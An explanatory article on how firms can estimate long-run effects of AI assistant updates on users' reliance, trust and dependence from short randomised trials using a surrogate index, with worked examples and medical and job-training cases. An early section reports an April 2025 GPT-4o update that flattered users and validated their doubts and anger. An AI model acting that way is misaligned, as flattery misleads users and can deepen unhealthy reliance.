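# Estimating the long-run effects of AI assistants on user reliance from short trials

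## Reliance, trust and dependence, and what a long-run effect is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks for people who write or speak to them in ordinary language. The firms that build them change them often, and usually test each change on some users for a few days or weeks before releasing it to everyone. Such a trial can show whether people like the new version and how much they use it at first, but not directly how much they will rely on the assistant a year later or whether they could still do their work without it. The surrogate index is a statistical method for this problem that uses records of past users to predict a late outcome from early measurements. Anyone using it must first decide which outcome to predict and which effect on that outcome to estimate.

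Short trials are the norm across the industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, puts the typical trial at between three days and three months. It also cites an earlier finding that most trials at 13 organizations ran for two weeks or less. The changes being tested usually stay in the product for several months or more than a year. Firms avoid longer trials because they tie up users and delay the next version, according to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Academic studies are often shorter still. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes its measurements within a single session.

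Nobody has a firm figure for how long dependence on an assistant takes to form. As a rough comparison, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) tracked how people learn to notice or ignore Google's search ads. Those habits shifted over months rather than days, and the studies usually ran for about three months. Ads are a weak guide because ignoring one takes no skill, but if habits with an assistant form at anything like that pace, a two-week trial will miss much of the change.

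A trial's length is only part of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, and that the company's launch checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Yet the fault was plain within days of release, and a longer trial with the same ratings might also have missed it, because those ratings did not measure it.

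### Random assignment and the average treatment effect

A hypothetical firm sells an assistant for office work. The current version gives a full answer at once, while a new "try-first" version asks the user to write an attempt before it shows its own answer. The firm compares the two in a four-week trial, but its managers want to know the new version's effect on the share of work tasks a user hands to the assistant in month 12.

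Suppose the firm let people pick a version. Those who picked try-first would probably be people who like working things out, and they would hand over fewer tasks whichever version they had. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, faced this difficulty in an experiment with fraction problems. Among participants who had an assistant, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers and 27% used it for hints or clarification. The answer-seekers later did worse on their own, but they had chosen how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues warn that the difference is not necessarily causal.

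With random assignment, a computer chooses each user's version of the assistant by chance, so the two groups are alike on average in skill, workload and curiosity, and in traits that nobody recorded. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference.

Each user has two potential outcomes, one under each version. Y(1) is the share of tasks the person would hand over with try-first, and Y(0) is the share with full answers. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which no one can observe because each person uses only one version during the four weeks. The average over everyone, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the average treatment effect, and the difference between the two group averages estimates it. If try-first users hand over 24% of their tasks in week four and full-answer users 30%, the estimate is −6 percentage points. The average effect can be zero even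 if try-first makes half the users hand over more tasks and the other half fewer.

Random assignment protects the comparison only if the firm counts everyone in the group the coin flip put them in. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped participants who solved fewer than three of 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. After this and an attention check, 185 of 191 people remained in the assistant group, against 120 of 163 in the group without one, because the weaker solvers had mostly been dropped from the second group. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test taken before the assistant appeared, and the two groups then lost similar proportions of participants. The firm would create the same bias if it dropped people who give up on the assistant, so it should keep them in the comparison and record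 their share as zero.

### Three people who differ

Reliance is how often a person hands tasks to an assistant or acts on its answers. Trust is a person's belief that the assistant's answers are good enough to act on. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce, or that leaves them less able to manage without the assistant. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, distinguishes all three in a review of questionnaires and tests.

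Ana, Ben and Carla are three of the firm's users. Ana thinks the assistant's answers are excellent, but she opens it only twice a month because she spends her days on site visits. Ben gives it a dozen tasks a day, but when the service went down last spring, he still finished everything, though more slowly. Carla trusts it less than Ben does because she has caught it inventing figures. She has twice decided to write her own reports, but both times she was using the assistant again by the afternoon. A usage log would show similar use by Ben and Carla, while a trust survey would rank Ana highest.

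Low trust with heavy use is also fairly common among real users. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people who used chatbots daily. One medical student kept using his chatbot after it made up a figure while giving investment advice, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's mathematics but still used it at two in the morning, when they couldn't ask a teacher. Neither case establishes dependence. A student with no other source of help at that hour differs from Carla, who has other ways to write a report and keeps failing to use them.

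One half of the definition can also hold without the other. Someone may have forgotten how to do a task by hand and never want to go back, while someone else keeps the skill but cannot break the habit of using the tool. Dependence is also not always harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and they do not count this as a loss of power over one's life. How much a lost skill matters depends on what it was for and how likely the tool is to fail.

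### How researchers measure each one

Usage logs are the easiest measure of reliance to collect, but they are also easy to misread. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) logged how many minutes a day 981 people used a chatbot over four weeks. The average was 5.3 minutes, but the researchers had asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, so the figure partly reflects the instruction. Logs also omit the tasks that people do without the assistant. The firm in the example wants to measure reliance as a share of tasks, so it needs a count of all tasks from a work diary or a ticketing system.

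A second way to measure reliance is to count how often people accept wrong advice. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 questions out of 100. One person accepts all 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones; another accepts 70 right answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the assistant 90% of the time, but the second accepts twice as many of its errors. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

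Finer measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when they start out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first and saw the advice afterwards. That procedure would spoil the firm's trial because the full-answer group would also have to try first. The firm would have to plant known errors instead, or run the test on a separate sample.

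Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Verí notes that scores on standard trust questionnaires predict people's willingness to rely on a system. But these scores are a poor substitute for observing behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis find that high ratings do not show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

Questionnaires for dependence measure different things. Some draw on addiction research and cover preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. A newer scale, the LLM-D12, separates instrumental from relational dependency. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) describes the instrumental part as the extent to which people build language models into their thinking and decisions. By the definitions above, that is close to plain reliance, so Ben could score high on it. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish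 Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) confirms that the scale leaves out loss of control, which is Carla's entire problem. Fang and colleagues used a different scale, on which people report distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.

Sharma and colleagues instead used language models to screen and grade 1.5 million Claude conversations, on a scale from users who function normally without the assistant to users who cannot function without it. This is the right distinction, but each grade is based only on what the user happens to mention in one conversation.

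The most direct test of the second half of dependence is to take the assistant away. Liu and colleagues gave people an assistant for about a dozen fraction problems, removed it without warning and set three more. In the second experiment, those people solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% in the group that had never had it. An assistant can also improve performance while people have it and lower their performance without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 raised high-school students' practice results by 48% and lowered their unaided exam results by 17%. However, a drop minutes after removal may be partly due to surprise, and it doesn't show whether people could cut down if they wanted to. To learn about dependence at one year, the firm would have to run a removal test at one year, and also ask some users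 to cut back and see whether they manage it.

### Several effects under one name

Even once the outcome is settled, "the long-run effect" is ambiguous because it depends on what happens after the trial. Here are invented figures for the firm's users under three histories.

| First four weeks | From then to month 12 | Share of tasks handed over in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | Full answers | 40% |
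| Try-first | Full answers | 39% |
| Try-first | Try-first | 28% |

Having try-first for the whole year lowers the share by 12 points, while having it for four weeks and then losing it lowers the share by one point. Both histories begin with the same four weeks, so they have the same trial result of −6 points, which differs from both effects.

Huang and colleagues write the two effects as separate formulas. Y(a, b) is the month-12 outcome of a person who has version a during the trial and version b afterwards, and 1 stands for try-first. The effect of keeping the new version is E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)]. The effect of having it briefly, which they call a carryover effect, is E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) gives a training course as an example of a brief treatment and a lasting change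 to an online product as an example of a continuing one. A firm that plans to launch try-first permanently needs the effect of keeping it. The carryover effect would matter if the firm planned to use try-first only in a new customer's first month, hoping the habit would last.

Schools, employers and regulators often want to compare having an assistant with having none. This comparison is nearly meaningless for the firm's chosen outcome, since people without the assistant hand it no tasks at all. It makes sense for outcomes such as unaided performance, but it requires a group without the assistant. Fang and colleagues had no such group, so they could not tell whether the fall in loneliness they saw over four weeks came from the chatbot or from something like the holidays. A trial of two versions would also miss any loss of skill that both caused equally, because the difference between them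 would be zero.

A long-run effect also depends on when it is measured. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines a long-term effect as the final impact once a product has launched and users have changed their behaviour in response, however long that takes. Tran and colleagues use a weighted average over all periods that gives more weight to early ones. An effect that was large in spring but gone by December would count towards their average but not towards a month-12 figure. The firm has chosen to estimate the effect at month 12 if each group kept its version throughout and neither version changed. The trial provides only four weeks of data on each group, so the firm has to extrapolate over the remaining eleven months.

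## How a surrogate index turns a short trial into a long-run estimate

A surrogate index estimates the trial's long-run effect using data from people who have already used the assistant for a year. If their behaviour in week four predicted their behaviour in month 12, the firm can apply the same relationship to the people in its trial. The firm then doesn't have to assume that the effect it sees in week four will still be there in month 12.

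### From medical trials to a combined index

The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may have to run for many years before enough patients have died or fallen ill to compare two treatments. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict condition for using an earlier measurement instead. Among patients with the same history on that measurement, the rate of the final outcome must be the same whichever treatment they received.

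The condition is hard to meet. Suppose researchers comparing breast cancer screening programmes want to count diagnoses of advanced cancer rather than deaths. Their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis hardly ever die of the disease. It must also be strict enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk of death whether or not they went to screening. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. A measurement that works for one pair of treatments may also fail for another. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs, but Prentice thought it unlikely to do so for drugs that lower cholesterol.

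Economists face the same problem with slower outcomes. Smaller school classes seem to raise adult earnings partly through skills that test scores miss, so test scores alone would understate the effect. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed combining several early outcomes, since the whole effect may operate through them together even if it doesn't operate through any single one. They also used a second dataset to estimate how the early outcomes relate to the late one, which earlier statistical work had taken as known. An early version of the idea appeared in 2016 as *Estimating Treatment Effects using Multiple Surrogates*, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published the final paper (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025).

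### The procedure

Write Y for the late outcome, S for the surrogates and X for what the firm knew about each person before the trial, such as their job and how much they already used the assistant. The surrogate index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average late outcome among past users who had surrogates s and starting characteristics x. The estimate takes three steps:

1. In the historical sample, fit a model that predicts Y from S and X.
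2. Put each trial participant's own S and X into the model to get a predicted late outcome for that person.
3. Average the predictions in each arm of the trial (the group with the new version and the group with the old one) and subtract.

Suppose the firm tests another change, a version that remembers a user's earlier projects. It has records of past users with three measurements: the share of tasks they handed over in week four, their trust in week four on a 100-point scale, and the share they handed over in month 12. Leaving starting characteristics aside, the best-fitting line through those records is

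predicted month-12 share = 10 + 0.6 × week-4 share + 0.2 × week-4 trust.

In the trial, people with the old version hand over 30% of their tasks in week four and rate their trust at 60. The line predicts a month-12 share of 10 + 18 + 12 = 40%. People with the memory version hand over 35% and rate their trust at 64, so their predicted share is 10 + 21 + 12.8 = 43.8%. The estimated long-run effect is the difference, 3.8 percentage points.

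With a linear model like this one, the firm can take a shortcut by multiplying the trial's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8 points. The constant of 10 drops out because it is the same in both arms. The estimate is smaller than the 5-point effect on reliance in week four because, among past users with equal trust, one extra point of reliance in week four went with only 0.6 of a point in month 12.

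The shortcut can give the wrong estimate when the relationship differs between kinds of people. Suppose the weight on week-four reliance is 0.9 for newcomers to the assistant and 0.3 for experienced users, and the trial has equal numbers of each. The average weight is still 0.6. If the memory version raises reliance by 10 points among newcomers and not at all among experienced users, the average increase is 5 points, so the shortcut gives 0.6 × 5, or 3 points, for the part of the estimate that comes from reliance. The correct figure is half of 0.9 × 10, or 4.5 points. A model that includes the difference between newcomers and experienced users, applied person by person, gives 4.5.

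Both sets of records must contain the same measurements. If the firm never asked past users about trust, it cannot use trust as a surrogate, even if it measures trust carefully in the trial. If one set records a variable more coarsely, such as experience in bands instead of months, Athey and colleagues suggest using the coarser version in both.

Usage logs have the opposite problem, because they offer hundreds of possible surrogates, most of them noisy. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) treats such measures as imperfect readings of a few underlying quantities through which the treatment affects the long-run outcome. For example, messages sent, days active and minutes spent might all reflect the strength of one habit. The paper builds the index with regularized regression, which shrinks the weights to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data.

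The analyst can also estimate the long-run effect by reweighting past users. The first step is to estimate the probability that a trial participant with a given combination of surrogates and starting characteristics was in the new-version arm, which Athey and colleagues call the surrogate score. The analyst then uses this score to weight past users so that they resemble first one arm and then the other, and compares the two weighted averages of what those users actually did in month 12. If the assumptions hold and the models fit well, both methods should give about the same estimate.

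### Three assumptions that the data cannot test

The difference in predictions equals the true long-run effect if three assumptions hold.

The first assumption is unconfoundedness, which means the people in the two arms would have behaved alike if they had used the same version. Random assignment guarantees this on average. Without random assignment, the analyst has to assume that assignment was as good as random among people with the same starting characteristics.

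Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of early measurements. If two trial participants have the same job, the same reliance in week four and the same trust, but only one had the memory version, then under surrogacy, knowing which one had it does not help predict how much either will rely on the assistant in month 12. In symbols, W is independent of Y given S and X, where W is the version a person had.

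Comparability requires that trial participants and past users with the same surrogates and starting characteristics have the same distribution of month-12 reliance. Participants' surrogates and starting characteristics must also fall within the range seen among past users. If no past user handed over 90% of their tasks in week four, the records hold no evidence about what such people do later.

It is easy to see from the layout of the data why the firm cannot check surrogacy or comparability when it needs the estimate.

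| | Old or memory version | Week-4 reliance and trust | Month-12 reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Past users | No comparison available | Known | Known |

Surrogacy is a claim about how the version relates to month-12 reliance, but no row contains both. The firm also has month-12 reliance for only one of the two groups that comparability concerns. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications in data of this form.

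Two invented cases illustrate this. In one, the true effect of the memory version in month 12 is 3.8 points. In the other, people with the memory version stop keeping their own project notes, so by autumn they cannot easily work without it, and the true effect is 9 points. If reliance and trust in week four are the same in both cases, the trial data are identical, and so are the records of past users, who never had the memory version. The estimate would therefore be 3.8 points in both cases.

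The 2019 version of the paper suggests checking the method within the trial by treating one of the surrogates as if it were the late outcome. The firm could use data from the first two weeks to predict the effect on reliance in week four, then compare that with the effect it observes. A large gap would be a useful warning. The check tests predictions only two weeks ahead, so a close match would be limited evidence for the long-run estimate.

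If surrogacy or comparability fails, 3.8 points is not a valid estimate of the effect on reliance in month 12, but random assignment alone still makes it a valid estimate of the memory version's effect on a weighted score of week-four reliance and trust. That score may be a better summary than either measure alone because its weights come from data rather than a manager's opinion.

### The job-training test

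Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. The research organisation MDRC had assigned people to the programme at random, and other researchers had followed them for 36 quarters, or nine years. Because the long-run result was known, Athey and colleagues could set it aside, estimate it from the early quarters and compare the estimate with the actual result.

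Riverside County served as the trial, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the comparison group. The historical sample was 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and the analysis ignored which of them had taken part in the programme. The surrogates were each person's employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the early quarters. The model also included personal characteristics and work history from before the programme. The late outcome was the share of all 36 quarters in which a person had a job.

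The programme raised that share by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.2. The table compares this benchmark with two estimates from early data. The simple early average is the programme's effect on employment up to that point.

| Quarters of data used | Simple early average | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
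| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

After six quarters, the index's estimate of the effect on employment was within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the simple average was nearly twice the true effect. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, and the effect on employment was large at first and then faded. Projecting the early average forward would have missed the fading, but the index accounted for it because records from the other counties showed how early employment translated into employment over nine years. Reweighting past participants with the surrogate score gave almost the same estimate as the index, 6.3 points. For earnings, the benchmark was $249 a quarter, the six-quarter index gave $239 and the simple average gave $327.

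With only one quarter of data, the index did badly, and the simple average happened to be closer. The programme's effect on employment was still growing, and three months of a person's record did little to predict what would follow.

Athey and colleagues had full nine-year records for everyone, so they could also test the assumptions directly. To test surrogacy, they checked in the Riverside data whether being in the programme still predicted nine-year employment after controlling for the surrogates and starting characteristics. With one quarter of surrogates, being in the programme added 5.2 points, almost exactly the amount by which the one-quarter index fell short. With six quarters, it added 0.4 points (standard error 0.8), so there was no sign that the assumption was violated.

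The comparability assumption failed its test. With six quarters of surrogates, the employment rate over the nine years was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same surrogates and characteristics. The standard error was 0.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 12 quarters, the gap was 1.5 points and the statistical evidence for it was stronger, although the surrogate index estimate was again very close to the benchmark.

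A surrogate index can estimate an effect correctly even when comparability fails, because some errors cancel. If everyone in Riverside worked 1.1 points less than the model predicted, the predictions for both arms would be too high by the same amount, and the difference between them would be correct. Errors in the weights do not cancel. If the right weight on week-four reliance in the firm's trial were 0.4 instead of 0.6, its estimate would fall from 3.8 to 2.8 points. The test in GAIN measured only the average gap between the counties, so it could not show whether the error behind that gap would bias the estimated effect.

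GAIN is good evidence that the method can work, but the test was easier than the firm's problem in at least two ways. First, the outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six that supplied the surrogates. An effect of 11.7 points over those six quarters contributes about 2 of the final 6.4 points, so nearly a third of the final effect had already been measured. The firm wants to estimate reliance in month 12 alone, and none of that month falls in the first four weeks. Second, Athey and colleagues knew the actual long-run effect, so they could see that six quarters were enough. An analyst in the 1980s with one quarter of data could not have checked whether it was enough, and would have reported an effect of 1.1 points.

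The 2019 version instead built the index from Riverside data and used it to predict the programme's effects in all four counties. The predictions matched the order of the actual effects, which were largest in Riverside, moderate in Alameda and San Diego, and small in Los Angeles. The published version fits the index without any Riverside data, which is a harder test of whether the index works in a new place.

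### Why the index looks more precise than the real outcome

The six-quarter index had a standard error of 0.6 points, half that of the estimate from the actual nine-year results. The published abstract still gives the 35% reduction in standard error reported in 2019.

The index makes the comparison of the two group averages less noisy because it leaves out part of the variation between people. In the firm's case, a user's reliance in month 12 depends partly on things that happen after week four, such as a new job, an illness or a change of manager. If surrogacy holds, these events are unrelated to which version a person had, so leaving them out does not bias the estimate.

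Say the firm has 1,000 people in each arm and that month-12 reliance has a standard deviation of 25 points across users. The standard error of the difference between the arms is 25 × √(2/1000), or about 1.1 points. If the surrogates explain 36% of the variance, the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the standard error drops to 0.7. This figure leaves out the uncertainty in the weights, which a proper analysis has to add. That uncertainty is small when the historical sample is very large. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, corrected an error in the original formula for the best precision such an estimate can reach.

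Athey and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was preferable to discard GAIN's long-term employment data even when they were available. This follows if surrogacy holds, but only the discarded data could show whether it does.

By the same arithmetic, a poor surrogate can make the estimate look more precise. If week-four reliance and trust explained only 4% of the variance in month-12 reliance, the predictions would have a standard deviation of 5 points and the standard error would be 0.2. The firm would report a narrower range even though it knew less about month 12. Something similar happened in GAIN, where the one-quarter index had the smallest standard error in the table but the least accurate estimate. A conventional 95% interval around that estimate would run from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below 6.4.

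Platform experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe also noted that intervals from an index are often much narrower than intervals from actual long-run results, especially when the surrogates explain little. They added that the index intervals leave out any bias from failed assumptions. Adding surrogates makes the set more likely to capture the whole effect but usually increases the standard error, as it did in GAIN when the number of quarters grew. An analyst who chose surrogates to make the estimate precise would therefore tend to choose too few.

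### What has reached chatbots so far

According to Chen and Ritzwoller, researchers have used the method to estimate the effects of free tuition on finishing college, of a monitoring technology on farmers' revenue in Paraguay, and of changes to Twitter on how much people used it. No published study appears to have used it to project people's reliance on, trust in or dependence on an AI assistant. Sigerson and colleagues focused on search engines and recommendation systems, and wrote only that a similar problem "may exist for chatbots" when a firm changes the language model or its instructions.

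The nearest published use on a working chatbot comes from Amazon. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues wanted to know whether an update had made users happier, but fewer than 5% of the chatbot's answers received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model had scored the answers on six qualities, including whether they stuck to their sources and covered the whole question. The researchers used those scores as surrogates. They learned from the rated answers how the scores related to feedback, then predicted the feedback users would have given on the unrated answers.

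Across all questions, users' ratings suggested that the update had improved satisfaction (an estimate of +0.164), while the index suggested that it had reduced satisfaction (−0.059). On the one topic that the update targeted, both estimates were negative, but the one based directly on ratings was about 12 times as large. Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the kind of people who leave ratings, and consider the index less biased because it covers many more answers. They may be right, but the index's weights come from the same self-selected ratings. The index corrects for the selection only if people who don't leave ratings would respond to the six qualities as raters do, and the data can't confirm that.

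The study also compared February with March, before and after the update, without random assignment. The chatbot received 1,413 questions in February and 6,616 in March, so the users and their questions may well have changed along with the model. A thumbs-up is also an immediate reaction to an answer, so filling in missing feedback, as the study does, is different from predicting what users will do months later.

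Zhao and colleagues then scored a revised model's answers to old questions before any user had seen them. The index predicted a small improvement of 0.029. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), written at Spotify, examines whether a firm can act on such a prediction. Schultzberg shows that surrogacy can hold perfectly among the users within every trial even though the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome across product changes. The surrogate effect can also predict the outcome effect across changes when surrogacy fails within trials. A firm that wants to skip trials therefore needs a collection of past changes for which it measured both effects.

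Schultzberg tried this on 183 tests of news headlines. A language model scored how informative each headline was, and the outcome was readers' clicks. After a correction for noise, differences in score explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Under Schultzberg's proposed rule, each of the 183 changes would still have needed a trial. A score designed to predict clicks, rather than to measure informativeness, might have done better.

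Some studies of chatbot users could provide data for a historical sample. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and found that those who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to be using chatbots at the follow-up (odds ratio 1.95). How much they treated the chatbot as a companion, or confided in it, did not clearly predict whether they continued. The link between early intensity and later use could supply a weight for the first step of the procedure. To estimate the effect of a new version, a firm would still need a randomised trial that measured intensity in the same way.

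## The surrogacy assumption, that early measures carry the whole effect

The firm's estimate of 3.8 points for its memory version assumes that the version affects reliance in month 12 only through its effects on reliance and trust in week four. If the version also affects that outcome in some other way, the estimate omits that part of the effect.

### Two ways the assumption fails

Surrogacy requires that, among trial participants with the same surrogate values and starting characteristics, month-12 reliance is unrelated to which version they had. Athey and colleagues also require every such combination to be possible with either version, since otherwise there would be nobody to compare.

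In a causal diagram of the assumption, one arrow runs from the version to the surrogates, another from the surrogates to month-12 reliance, and no other path connects the version to month-12 reliance.

The first kind of failure is a direct effect, where the version affects the outcome without going through the surrogates. Suppose the memory version keeps track of each project so well that people stop practising how to summarize a project. In week four they use the assistant about as much as they otherwise would and trust it no more or less, so neither surrogate reflects the change. By month 12 they have lost some of that skill, so they hand over more work. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an extreme case in medical trials, where a treatment affects an early measure and survival by two unrelated routes. The early measure can then predict survival well among patients even though none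 of the treatment's effect on survival passes through it.

The assumption fails in a second way when an unmeasured trait affects both the surrogates and the late outcome, even if the treatment has no direct effect on that outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time among users of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more now and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions.

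For the firm, the trait might be workload. Suppose two people both hand over 35% of their tasks in week four, one with the memory version and one with the old version. The first would have handed over about 30% without the memory feature. The second reached 35% without it, probably for another reason, such as a heavier workload. If that workload lasts, the second person will hand over more tasks in month 12 than the first. Knowing which version each person had therefore helps to predict month 12, so surrogacy fails. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it balances workload between the two arms as a whole, but not between people the analyst has matched on something that happened after the trial began.

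The resulting estimate is usually too large. The firm's index gives week-four reliance a weight of 0.6. Suppose half of that weight reflects habits that carry forward and the other half reflects workload. The memory version changes people's habits but not their workload, so its true effect is 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4, or 2.3 points instead of the estimated 3.8.

Bibaut and colleagues show how firms that have run many randomised trials can correct for this. They learn the weights by comparing the arms of past trials instead of individuals. Workload is about equal across randomly assigned arms, so if arms with more early use also have more late use, the product changes are the likely reason. In small arms, though, chance can put more busy people in one arm and raise both its early and late averages. Running more small trials does not remove the resulting bias, so Bibaut and colleagues split each arm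 at random and take the early measure from one part and the late outcome from the other. The method still needs early measures that capture, at least indirectly, every way the changes affect late use. The firm in the example cannot use the method because all its past users had the old version.

### The size of the bias

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the error when surrogacy fails but comparability holds:

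true effect − estimate = E[ {μ(S, 1, X) − μ(S, 0, X)} × ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ]

The term μ(s, w, x) is average month-12 reliance among trial participants with surrogates s, version w and starting characteristics x, where w is 1 for the memory version. The surrogate score ρ(s, x) is the probability that a participant with surrogates s and characteristics x had the memory version. The probability given x alone is ρ(x), which is one half in a trial with equal arms.

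The first factor, in curly brackets, is the gap in month-12 reliance between the two versions among people with the same surrogates. The gap is +2 when the lost skill adds 2 points and −1.5 in the workload example, so the formula covers both kinds of failure.

The second factor measures how much uncertainty remains about which version a person had once the surrogates are known. If the surrogates don't help identify the version, ρ(s, x) is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25/0.25, or 1, so the whole gap becomes bias. If they indicate a 90% probability that the person had the memory version, the factor is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

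The bias shrinks when the surrogates reveal which version a person had. If there is a direct effect, comparability requires the historical sample to contain people with both versions. Past users whose surrogates look like those of memory users will therefore mostly have had the memory version themselves, and their month-12 records already include the lost skill.

The firm's records come only from the old version, so they can't include the effect of the lost skill. Trial participants now differ on average from past users with the same surrogates, so comparability fails as well. For this case, Athey and colleagues add a second term to the formula, equal to the difference between participants and past users weighted by how far the surrogates move the score away from ρ(x). Suppose the score is 0.8 for half the participants and 0.2 for the other half, and the lost skill adds 2 points for everyone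 who has the memory version. The first term is then 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 points and the second is 0.72, for a total of 2. With old-version records and a constant direct effect, the total equals the full direct effect however far the surrogates move the score. The firm therefore reports an effect of 3.8 points for the memory version, when the true effect is 5.8.

The job-training test was more forgiving here, because its historical sample included people who had been through a programme of the same kind.

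### The surrogate paradox

An omitted effect can also work in the opposite direction. For example, the memory version might sometimes put a detail from one client's project into another client's report, so that by week four some users have had to apologise to a client. They still find the assistant useful for everyday work, so their use and trust ratings hold up, but over the following months they stop giving it client reports. If this lowers month-12 reliance by 5 points on average, the true effect is 3.8 − 5 = −1.2 points, and the firm would wrongly announce that the memory version increases reliance.

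Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, used the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment raises the surrogate, and raising the surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. The signs of the first two effects are therefore not enough to determine whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome.

Chen and colleagues showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets Prentice's condition. Suppose past users who handed the assistant 20% of their tasks in week four handed it 10% in month 12, while those at 40% stayed at 40% and those at 80% fell to 50%. More early reliance always goes with more late reliance. With the old version, nearly everyone is at 40% in week four. A new version moves half of them down to 20% and the other half up to 80%. Average reliance rises from about 40% to 50% in week four but falls from about 40%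 to 30% in month 12. An index correctly predicts the month-12 fall if it follows the curved relationship between early and late reliance and makes a prediction for each person. Comparing only the week-four averages or fitting a straight line wrongly predicts a rise.

Unmeasured traits can also produce the paradox. In an example from Bibaut and colleagues, a change to a streaming service greatly increases viewing among people who were never likely to cancel and slightly reduces it among people on the verge of cancelling. Total viewing and cancellations both rise. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, suggest that the effect on the whole distribution of a measure may be a better guide than the effect on its average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions for ruling out the paradox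 that can be checked with observed data. Ruling it out establishes only the sign of the effect, so an estimate of 3.8 could still be far too high or too low.

The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the irregular beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, the researchers first gave the drugs openly to find patients whose irregular beats fell by 80 to 90%, then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo.

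*Final Report CAST Study* (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) gives one-year survival as 90% with the drugs and 95% with placebo.

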